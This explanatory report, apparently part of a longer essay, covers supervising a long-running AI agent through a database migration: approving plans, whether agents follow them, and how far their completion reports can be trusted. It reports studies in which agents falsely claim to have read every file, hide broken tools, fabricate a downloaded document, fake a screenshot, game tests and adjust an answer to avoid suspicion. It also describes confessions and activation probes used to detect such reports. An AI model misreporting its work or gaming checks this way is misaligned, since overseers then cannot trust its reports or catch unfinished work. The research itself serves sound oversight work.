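Coding tools would be a good place to test this with current models, since many now have a mode in which the agent drafts a plan and waits for permission to start. Controlled studies of plan approval are hard to find. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 202 developers, but it covers the approval of individual actions, not plans. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

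### Does the agent keep to the plan?

Approving a plan helps little if the agent doesn't follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open models write plans for web, software and simulated household tasks. The models then worked in an ordinary agent loop with access to the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program checked whether they carried out every step it could score, in the declared order, with any number of extra actions allowed in between.

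The agents kept to the plan in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The range was 13% to 69% for plans of four or five steps and 0% to 33% for plans of more than ten, although some of these figures come from few runs. An agent has more chances to stray from a long plan. If it had a 98% chance of keeping to each subtask, independently of the others, it would keep to all 40 subtasks of the migration 45% of the time.

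This test is strict, since it treats a harmless swap of two steps the same as a skipped step. But keeping to a plan does seem to help. When software controlled the order of the work, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on a set of real software bugs. Some of the gain on the household tasks may have come from trying several plans and keeping the best result, as the most successful method there did.

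Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models fixed software bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. They measured compliance as

PC = (C × O × F)^(1/3)

where C is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, O the share that it started in the right order, and F a score that falls below 1 if the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the patch has C = 0.5, O = 0.5 and F = 1, so it scores 0.63. That sounds respectable for an agent that never tested anything. A compliance score can't tell a manager whether the missing half of the plan was the half she cared about.

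The models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than without one, and reminding them of it every five steps reduced violations and improved success. But a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. No person approved the plan in either study, so these results don't show whether agents follow a plan more closely when someone has approved it.

Following a plan strictly can also do damage when the plan is wrong, as the currency task shows. Some participants could supervise every action but not edit the plan. A participant who noticed that the dollars were still unsold could not add the missing step, and none of the 64 people in that group ended with a correct result.

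### When a changed plan needs fresh approval

The manager already has to decide on any change to the plan's goal, criteria, checks, dependencies or limits. She should also reconsider her approval whenever a discovery undermines an assumption she relied on when she gave it, even if none of the plan's steps has changed. The plan should therefore list her assumptions.

| What happens in the migration | Ask the manager again? | Reason |
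|---|---|---|
| The agent loads customers in smaller batches | No, but record it | The output, checks and limits stay the same |
| The manager asks for the load to start an hour later | No, if nothing else changes | She has already decided |
| The spare server is too small, so the agent proposes to restore only part of the backup | Yes | The check before the deletion would be weaker |
| The agent finds 300 customers who share a number with someone else | Yes | The plan assumed that each number belongs to one customer |

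The second row reflects a complaint about Magentic-UI, which returns to the user for approval whenever it needs a new plan. Three of the 12 participants found it excessive to have to approve a change they had requested. If the agent's new version makes only the changes the manager asked for, the agent just needs to record it. If it changes anything else, the agent should show her those extra changes, not the whole plan.

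The agent shouldn't decide for itself that its change is minor. Ordinary software can compare two versions of the plan and pause the work if a protected entry differs. Discoveries are harder to handle, because someone has to recognise that a fact contradicts an assumption. Magentic-UI's treatment of risky actions could serve as an example. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, allows those that never are, and has a separate model judge the rest. A similar judge could compare the agent's discoveries with the listed assumptions, though it would sometimes miss a contradiction.

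The manager can reduce late discoveries by approving the migration in two parts. She first approves the six subtasks that survey the old database, which need permission only to read it and write to the agent's own folder. She approves the other 34 after seeing the results, including the customers without an email address and the 300 with shared numbers.

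## How much does an agent's report of completion tell us?

Once the manager has approved a part of the plan, most of what she hears about the work comes from the agent's reports that subtasks are done. How much these reports should reassure her depends on what the agent would have written if the work were unfinished. A report of completion is conclusive if the agent always discloses missing work, but it gives her no evidence if the agent reports success whatever happens, even if such reports are usually true.

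### Reviews that agents could have finished

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough measurement of overclaiming. Its test, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios in which an agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The agent audits the security of a billing service (100 files), reviews a cloud infrastructure (100), decides whether a payments service is ready for release (221), checks mathematical proofs (240) or plans a software team's next stretch of work (519). The tools work and no file is missing. The largest folder takes up only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models. The instructions ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

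Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs.

A program searched each trace for text from the files. It counted a file as touched if the agent or one of its subagents had received at least one line that appears in no other file. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, then read what the agent had delivered and a list of the files it had and hadn't touched. If the agent hadn't touched every file, the judge decided whether it had admitted this, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading.

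| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Undisclosed gap | False completion claim | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
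| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| All models | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%), and misled the reader in 80.4% of those. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 touched only one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 files of the payments service, "not a sample", although it had not opened 46 of them. False claims were roughly as common among agents that had read under 10% of the material as among those that had read almost everything.

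The undisclosed gaps are harder to judge. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had read text from only 136 of them. For a reader who thinks an agent needn't volunteer such a gap, the relevant figure is 52.8% of incomplete runs, which counts only false claims. Agents can do better by disclosing the gap, as Claude Opus 5 did in one of its reviews of the proofs. It said how many proofs it had read line by line and described the unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

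### Whether the missing files mattered

To test whether the files agents skipped mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as stored payment-card numbers or a backup job that reports success when it fails. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects in their scenarios, agents that left a gap undisclosed missed 42%, and agents that touched every file missed 32%.

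Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 77%, but they had at least told the reader not to rely on the review. These rates pool scenarios of unequal difficulty. Admissions were more common in the proof review, where defects were also harder to detect, and a similar imbalance could explain part of the difference between 58% and 32%. But whether agents had read the relevant lines clearly mattered, since they reported 83% of defects when all of those lines had reached them and 2% when some or all hadn't.

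About a third of the defects went unreported even when the agent had touched every file. To investigate, the researchers gave a model a single defective proof to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, as if the file contained the correct version, and said it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers' interpretation is that the model may have recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given.

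### How far to trust the numbers

The 67.9% does not estimate how often agents skip files in ordinary work. The researchers deliberately made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce false claims. They also refined the scenarios mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for that model. The test also has only five scenarios, which is a small number even if each one is run many times.

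The coverage measure can overstate how much an agent read, because it credits the agent with a whole file after the agent sees one line. Of the runs credited with every file, 18% had read less than half the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol said it had read all 240 proofs and its run counted as complete, but it had read only 57% of the lines in the proof folder.

The AI judge is probably a smaller problem. When Smyth and colleagues had it judge each run eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of runs, and most disagreements were about whether to class a misleading report as a false claim or an undisclosed gap. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but this judge's task was fairly easy because a program had already established which files the agent had missed. The judge only had to decide what the report said about them.

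### What a claim adds

Bayes' rule turns such counts into a measure of evidence. Let b be the share of jobs that the agent finishes, known as the *base rate*. Let c be the share of finished jobs that it reports as finished, and f the share of unfinished jobs that it also reports as finished. The probability that a job is finished, given that the agent claims it is, equals

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

If "finished" means that the agent touched every file, OverclaimBench gives b = 366/1,140 = 0.32 and f = 409/774 = 0.53. If we assume that every agent that touched all the files also said so (c = 1), the formula reduces to 366 / (366 + 409), or 47%. The agent's report therefore raises the manager's estimate of the chance that the review is complete from 32% to 47%.

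The assumption about c, the share of complete runs that come with a claim of completion, is generous. In one complete security audit, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna listed the areas it had covered but never claimed to have read every file. If only 80% of complete runs came with a claim, the result would be 42%. The result is also lower if "finished" means that the agent read every line. Only 19% of runs met that standard, and even if all of them claimed a complete review, a claim would raise the probability that a run had met it from 19% to just 28%.

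A report that simply mentions no gap is even weaker evidence that the work is complete. Counting both false claims and undisclosed gaps, 622 incomplete runs ended with such a report, so the probability of completion rises only from 32% to 37%, or 366 / (366 + 622). An admission is much more informative, because an agent has little reason to report a gap that doesn't exist. The manager should therefore believe an agent that says the work is incomplete, but agents said so in only 152 of the 774 incomplete runs.

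Customer service looks much better. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted 8,146 successes and 616 false claims of success in 9,876 simulated conversations. If every success came with a claim, a claim raises the probability of success from 82% to 93%. (The wording of another 361 failed conversations was ambiguous. If all of those were claims as well, the figure would be 89%.)

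Most of the difference between 47% and 93% comes from the base rate. The customer-service agents were only somewhat more honest, claiming success in 36% of their failures compared with 53%. The table applies both values of f to different base rates, again with c = 1.

| Share of jobs the agent finishes | Probability after a claim, if f = 36% | Probability after a claim, if f = 53% |
|---|---|---|
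| 32% (OverclaimBench) | 57% | 47% |
| 50% | 74% | 65% |
| 82% (customer service) | 93% | 90% |
| 95% | 98% | 97% |

Completion claims would still be true only 57% of the time in the file reviews with the franker agents, and 90% of the time in customer service with the less frank ones. When an agent nearly always succeeds, nearly all its claims are true, but the reader learns little from them. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, its claim raises the probability that it completed the task by only two or three percentage points.

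The second row describes an agent working at its 50% time horizon. If it reports that the job is complete, there is still a chance of about one in four to one in three that the job is unfinished. Claims are therefore least reliable on difficult jobs, where the manager most wants reassurance. The table uses a fixed value of f, although f probably varies with the job's difficulty.

Suppose the migration agent actually completes 95% of its 40 subtasks. On average, two would be unfinished, and with these values of f the agent would report about one of them as finished, in a report that looks like those for the 38 subtasks it did finish.

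How much a claim tells us also depends on the model. On the same assumptions, an explicit claim of a complete review raises the probability that the review was complete from 22% to 33% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 18% to 69% for Grok 4.6, which rarely made a false claim. The figure for Grok is uncertain, because a model that seldom claims a complete review when it has skipped files might also seldom claim one when it has read everything. In that case, c would be well below 1.

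### What happens when the agent has helpers

One way to raise the base rate is to have the agent divide the reading among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested this in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, telling the agent to use subagents in half of the runs and forbidding them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 87% | 97% |
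| Planted defects reported | 50% | 70% |
| Runs that touched every file | 258 of 600 | 405 of 600 |
| Incomplete runs with a false completion claim | 61% | 50% |
| Incomplete runs that were misleading | 81% | 94% |

Delegation improved the reviews. By the same calculation as before, it also made a claim of complete coverage more likely to be true, from 55% without subagents to 81% with them. This is mainly because more reviews were complete, since agents with subagents still falsely claimed complete coverage in half of their incomplete runs.

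The rise in the last row was statistically significant for the Claude models, but it doesn't necessarily mean that delegation made agents less candid. The two groups of incomplete runs aren't alike, because subagents completed many reviews that would otherwise have had gaps. The 195 that remained incomplete may be the ones where a gap was easiest to overlook, and only six of them came from Claude Opus 5.

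When a lead agent delegates work, the manager also depends on the subagents' reports, because the lead agent often knows what they did only from what they tell it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. If the lead agent reports no gap, the probability that the review is complete rises only from 68% to 69%.

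### Reports during the work

In a job of several days, people also want to know how far the agent has got, and some software uses the model's own progress reports to decide whether to continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, checked such reports in simulated customer service for a telecom company, using the benchmark that also supplied Advani's conversations. They told each model to end every message to the customer with one of four labels, meaning that it was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something but not finished, or had completed the task. A program determined the correct stage by replaying the conversation and reading the state of the simulated system. (It couldn't separate the first two stages, so it accepted either label for both.)

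Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks usually left the label out. Among the others, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right more than 90% of the time before they had changed anything and nearly 90% of the time once the task was complete. When they had made some changes but not finished, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time.

Most of these errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst in the middle of a task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels were for a stage the task had already passed. In the rest, the model claimed completion too early. In the migration, an agent making the first kind of error might load half the customers and then report that it is ready to begin. A colleague who believed the report might start the load a second time.

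GPT-6 Astra's official score was zero because it wrapped its replies in a data format that the scoring program rejected. With the wrapper removed, it showed the opposite weakness. It was right at all 726 points in the middle of a task, but at only 48% of the 135 points where the task was complete. Whenever it named the wrong stage for a completed task, it named an earlier one. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate in the middle of tasks than at the end.

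Some of these late errors may come from ambiguity about what "complete" means. When the correct outcome was to hand the customer over to a human, the benchmark counted the task as complete after the handover, but a model could reasonably think the customer's problem was still unsolved. Models also tended to wait for the customer to confirm that everything worked. This kind of caution is a fairly minor error for a manager, since it leads to an extra question rather than a lost database.

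These results also show that a completion claim can be strong evidence. GPT-6 Astra said "completed" at about 65 points where the task was complete and at no more than one where it wasn't. The lack of a claim, however, was little evidence that the task was incomplete. Advani, also looking at telecom tasks, found just 15 false claims of success against 3,608 real successes. But these tasks are much shorter than a migration, and the simulated customer can see whether the phone works.

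Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios in scheduling and customer support so they could demand a report at any stage they chose. In these scenarios, the models mostly failed by omitting the report or carrying on with the next action instead. Telling the model the true stage generally didn't close the gap, so not knowing the stage can't be the whole explanation.

In another test, the researchers took away a tool the models needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%, although the task was no closer to done. Perhaps the models meant that their own part was complete, but a manager who reads "completed" on a status page can't tell whether it refers to that part or the whole task. A plan that spreads work across several agents should define "completed" for each of them.

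### When the tools break

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that couldn't finish their work, unlike those in OverclaimBench, which could. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with a built-in obstacle, such as a broken file reader, a file without the requested information or a document that didn't exist.

When the file reader was broken, the agents answered without mentioning the problem in an average of 62.5% of runs, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When they had to download and analyse a document that didn't exist, they hid the failure in 61% of runs. In 45% of runs, they wrote a document themselves, saved it and presented it as the download. The 45% excludes runs in which the reply or the document hinted that the text was synthetic. GPT-5 never faked the document, but it hid the broken file reader in 62.5% of runs.

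The wording of the request made a large difference. In further tests with three of the worst models, the agents hid the problem in 88% to 95% of runs when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, and in 48% to 73% when they didn't. A multiple-choice question with no option for "I couldn't open the file" encourages guessing. Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, but they still hid the failure in 25% to 50% of runs.

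Guo and colleagues made every task impossible to complete as requested, so their base rate of completion is zero by design. Their results describe only f, the behaviour of agents that have failed, and cover only models from 2025 or earlier. We can't tell from them how often a user will meet a false claim, because that also depends on how often files are missing or tools break in the user's own work.

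Two newer papers report lower rates. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents encountered real faults in files, databases and web services, and 6% to 26% of the runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports 10% to 25%, depending on the prompt. The three set-ups differ too much for the lower rates to show that agents have become more honest.

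In both newer papers, agents behaved much better when the failure was obvious. In the first, agents mostly reported the problem when a tool refused access, but fabricated results in up to 38% of runs when it returned partial data. In the second, their behavior depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response was marked as a failure.

A developer's informal experiment with a browser agent supports the same conclusion. The agent attempted four small tasks on web pages, such as logging in or deleting items until one was left, and a program checked the final page against a condition fixed in advance. Two models each attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. They succeeded in 64, ran out of steps in 5 and falsely reported success in the other 91. Neither model ever reported failure, so a claim of success raised the probability of success only from 40% to 41%.

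But when the developer ended the login session halfway through the task, which brought back the login page, one of the models reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. The experiment is a weak basis for any general rate, since one person built the test, ran it and checked the results, with only four tasks and two fairly small models. It does show that f can be close to 1. It also shows that an average can hide large differences between tasks, since both models logged in successfully every time but almost always failed two of the other tasks.

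The migration's import tool skips the 18,400 customers without an email address and doesn't return an error. An agent that would have honestly reported a crash could easily report this import as a success. The manager can make the failure easier to notice by requiring the tool to return an error whenever it rejects a record.

### Complaints from real users

In all of these studies, the researchers set the tasks. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead examines 20,574 real sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. An AI model searched the logs for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass removed those that the log didn't support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked a sample of 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

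The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of these episodes. Typically, it said that a feature worked or that an upload or test had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. The percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions or completion claims. About 3,640 episodes involved misreporting, so at most 18% of the sessions can contain such an episode.

The true share of sessions with a false claim could still be higher, because the method only finds claims that a developer noticed and objected to in writing. It misses cases where the developer fixed the problem without comment, and cases where the developer believed the agent, which can do the most harm. The logs came from developers who had made them public or agreed to share them, so they may not represent work inside companies.

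Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, but complaints became less frequent per message, so the growing share doesn't mean that agents made more false claims. The rise wasn't statistically significant within either kind of tool, code editors or command-line programs. Part of it could reflect the growing number of command-line sessions in the data, because misreporting makes up a larger share of complaints in those sessions.

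Tang and colleagues show that false completion claims regularly cause trouble in ordinary use, which no laboratory test can establish. But their data can't be used to estimate b or f, because nobody counted the successful jobs or the unnoticed false claims. Among the complaints with a resolution recorded in the logs, the agent had corrected itself without prompting in only 3%.

The manager can collect better numbers for her own agent. The data team checks every lowest-level subtask anyway, so someone only has to record the agent's claim next to the check's result. The six subtasks that survey the old database are too few to estimate f. But if the agent falsely reports even one of them as finished, she has a good reason to check the 12 that load the records more carefully.

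## Why do agents report success falsely, and can training stop it?

The manager learns how often the agent is wrong by comparing its claims with the data team's checks, but this doesn't explain why it is wrong. Training may have rewarded reports that looked successful. The agent may have formed a habit of announcing completion because its training tasks always ended that way. Or it may be mistaken about what happened. The remedy depends on the cause, since training in honesty won't help an agent whose own notes wrongly show 1,200,000 customers in the new database.

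### Rewards for looking finished

Developers train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader can be a program, a person or another model, and it sometimes accepts unfinished work.

Suppose an accepted report earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0. Let g be the chance that the grader accepts a false report of success, and let a be the reward for admitting failure. An agent that has failed earns more on average from a false report whenever g > a. If admitting failure earns nothing, any chance of fooling the grader gives the agent an incentive to report falsely. The incentive is strongest where work is hard to check, because g is highest there.

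Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave an explanation of this kind in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He calls the behaviour *apparent-success-seeking*, meaning that the model tries to look as if it has done well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects that it comes from a jumble of drives and rules of thumb that scored well in training, rather than from a single deliberate goal, and he mainly blames poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

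Greenblatt's evidence is his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left parts out and reported that it had finished, often with a long list of what it had done. It tended to skip the harder parts that a program couldn't easily test. In one case, he asked it to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its report, the model described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the program backward compatible.

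Greenblatt also set up his scaffold so that the agent could stop only after writing a fixed sentence saying, roughly, that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence when it wasn't true.

These are one person's impressions, and Greenblatt says that his tasks push the models to their limits and that ordinary supervised programming probably shows less of this behaviour. He also suggests that some of the early stopping may have occurred because training penalised long runs or cut them off, since Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window ran out. That would not explain why the model didn't report the missing work.

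He gave a probability of about 70% that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% that it would virtually disappear. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work so hard to check that human experts often disagree about it.

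Broader evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter Secure AI Now, 16% of apparently successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating, a figure METR describes as a minimum. METR also documented 44 incidents of agents exceeding their assignment, deceiving people or both. One agent faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the task was complete.

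METR found agents strongest on tasks where progress is easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, and significantly weaker on work that requires strategic judgement. This fits Greenblatt's explanation, since training can only reward good work that a grader can recognise. But work that requires judgement may be harder for the models even if a grader can recognise when it is done well.

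The 44 incidents can't be used to calculate a rate, because METR drew them from system cards (the safety reports that companies publish with their models), private disclosures and its own tests. Companies could also withdraw without METR disclosing it, and METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These arrangements are more likely to have made the companies look better than worse. OpenAI has since published six more cases from training and evaluation, which Colliander (2026) summarises in *Avslöjandet* from a BBC report. In some of them, models made up figures or hid mistakes.

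### A habit of announcing success

A model could learn to make false claims without earning a reward for one. Suppose every task in its training was solvable, and every example ended with finished work and a report of success. The model would learn to report success after its last tool call, and it would have no examples of what to write when the job was unfinished.

If agents falsely report success because training rewarded it, the false claims should be concentrated where graders couldn't check the work, whereas a mere habit should produce them everywhere. Greenblatt's observation that Opus 4.5 skipped the parts that were hard to test therefore supports the reward explanation.

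*MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that false reports come from habit. It tested small open models on tasks with missing files and broken tools, similar to those of Guo and colleagues, and on tasks that could be completed. One version of the instructions urged the agent not to give up easily. Replacing it with neutral wording didn't change the rate of false reports for one model and lowered it only from 81% to 74% for another, so these agents evidently didn't need encouragement to claim success. Asking them to report their limitations lowered the rates to 38% and 33%, which suggests they could often report honestly but didn't do so by default.

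A model trained by a lenient grader might behave the same way, so this evidence doesn't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require training two copies of a model with the same strict grader, one only on tasks that end in success and the other on a mix that includes honest failures. If only the first copy made false claims, habit would be enough to explain them.

### When the agent is mistaken

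Long tasks give an agent many chances to lose track of what happened. When the history nears the context window's limit, some tools replace the older part with a summary, a process called *compaction*. The agent then relies on the summary for everything the tool removed.

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) describes how this went wrong in Claude Code on 11 July 2026. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 started a script that sent a series of queries to an outside service. The first two results appeared on the screen, but the system hit a time limit and killed the script before it saved them. The compaction summary still recorded both queries as completed, with their results. A new session, running on Opus 4.6, treated the summary as fact, and so did a separate chat session when the user mentioned the results there. The output file contained only 11 failed attempts.

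The paper's explanation is that the summary treated what had appeared on the screen as if the script had saved it. The killed script had returned an error code, but the summary didn't mention it. (It is unclear which run wrote the 11 failures to the file, given that the killed script supposedly wrote nothing.)

The same user ran into three similar failures within two days. In one, a process meant to copy data between databases had been failing silently for 20 days, and the model reported it as operational because it had seen no error. All four cases come from one heavy user of one tool, so they show that this kind of mistake happens but not how often.

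This could easily happen in the migration. Suppose the import tool prints a line for each batch and the server kills it after 700,000 customers. If the summary contains only "customer import ran, batches successful", the next session will start loading orders for customers who were never imported. The paper recommends that the summary keep each command's exit code with its output, and mark the results as unconfirmed if the command failed. That would help here, but not with the 18,400 rejected customers, because the import that rejected them returned no error.

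An agent can also repeat another agent's mistake. Greenblatt saw agents get important facts wrong, apparently because another agent's misleading write-up had convinced them. The later agent's false report is then an honest mistake, even if the earlier agent was being dishonest. Agents also misread their instructions, and may then complete the wrong task and truthfully describe it as done.

Asking an agent whether it finished the task is a rough way to tell a mistake from the other causes of a false report. When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't, so the information was available and the model had left it out of its report. An agent that was mistaken because it had inherited a bad summary would answer yes.

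The question can influence the answer, though. Greenblatt once asked a model to review something that had no problems, and it repeatedly asked him which problem he was hinting at. The manager should therefore ask the same question after every subtask, including those that have passed their checks. If the agent also expresses doubts about the subtasks that passed, she can learn little from its doubts.

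### Why the manager doesn't need to know the agent's intent

METR's report describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a task. According to Secure AI Now, the agent then deliberately widened the margin of error on its own answer so that the result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". An analysis of the model's internal activity found that patterns associated with "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" were active. This comes closer to showing intent than most cases do, but few users can examine a model's internal activity, and inferring a motive from an active pattern still requires interpretation.

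Xu and colleagues argue that nobody can infer intent from an agent's actions alone. They therefore call a report *unfaithful* if it claims or strongly implies completion that the trace doesn't support, whatever the reason. The manager can also ignore the reason when she estimates how likely a reported job is to be finished, because her estimate depends on how often the agent makes false claims, not why.

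The reasons for false reports affect how far she can generalise from a good record. An agent that forgets something is about as likely to do so on a subtask that the data team checks thoroughly as on one that the team barely checks. But if training has rewarded the agent for whatever a grader would accept, its failures will be concentrated in the subtasks with weak checks, and 30 passed subtasks will be poor evidence about the ten that nobody can test properly. Unreflective habits from training would have this effect even if the agent weren't scheming.

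### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

If false reports earn more reward than admitting failure whenever g > a, developers can make graders harder to fool or raise the reward for admitting failure. Raising that reward also weakens the incentive to try. Suppose an agent could finish a difficult task 20% of the time and would otherwise admit failure. If admissions earn nothing, trying raises its average reward by 0.2 compared with giving up at once. If every admission earns 0.3, trying raises it by only 0.14, from 0.3 to 0.44, so a penalty of 0.15 for long runs would make giving up the better choice.

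OpenAI avoided this when it trained GPT-5, according to the model's August 2025 system card. It built tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example by disabling a tool or making it return errors, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Because OpenAI had created the obstacles, it knew the admissions were justified.

GPT-5 did much better than its predecessor, o3, on OpenAI's own tests. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 87% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. OpenAI estimates that the share of deceptive responses in ordinary ChatGPT conversations fell from 4.8% to 2.1%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the training.

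Outside tests by Guo and colleagues were less encouraging, since GPT-5 still hid the broken file reader in most runs. Evidently, a model that has learned to admit one kind of failure doesn't necessarily admit others.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach, which is to ask the model for a second report. After the model has answered, a system message requests a *confession*, in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements. During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore get a reward for admitting it without losing any reward for its answer.

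*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can favor honest confessions even when a model could fool the confession grader as well as the task grader. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of tricking the task grader. Cheating then has a higher expected reward than trying to solve the problem. Lying in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time. But the model can easily point to the line of code that tricked the task grader, and the confession grader can easily confirm this. Confessing honestly therefore has a higher expected reward than lying, as long as the confession grader accepts honest confessions more than 50% of the time.

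OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter alternating between 12-word and 18-word sentences. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their length, and the grader increasingly missed such failures. The same grader scored the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

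OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tried it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, it broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases, including those where it followed its instructions. If it had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, the later version was more likely to report clearly that it had failed an objective, while the earlier version often expressed uncertainty. Results appeared to worsen on a test of deliberate underperformance, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a high score.

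These experiments involved one model and fairly little training, and OpenAI calls them a proof of concept. The main limitation for long tasks is that in almost all the missed violations, the model was confused or hadn't noticed its mistake. For example, if the migration agent were asked for a confession about the customer import, it would list "load all 1,200,000 customers" and mark it as fully achieved. Confessions are therefore most useful against false reports that the agent could have corrected.

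### Monitoring a model's internal activity

MCAIR, the system that Xu and colleagues built, detects problems using the model's *activations* rather than its words. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. MCAIR feeds those from the first step of the task, the last few steps and the current one into a *probe*, a simple statistical formula that estimates the risk that the agent's final report will be false. If the estimated risk exceeds 50%, MCAIR interrupts the agent and asks it to check its progress against the evidence, including whether a tool failed or it used a substitute source. MCAIR repeats the check before the agent submits its final report.

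Xu and colleagues trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs by three open models that are small by current standards (8 to 14 billion parameters). People had judged 940 of these runs unfaithful. When comparing a random faithful run with a random unfaithful one, the probe assigned the higher risk to the unfaithful run about 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. The best AI judge, which read the agent's report and some or all of the trace, did so 83% to 84% of the time. The judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, so a current model might match the probe.

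The researchers tested the interruptions on two of the models. The table shows the share of runs with an unfaithful report.

| Model | Instructions | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up easily | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
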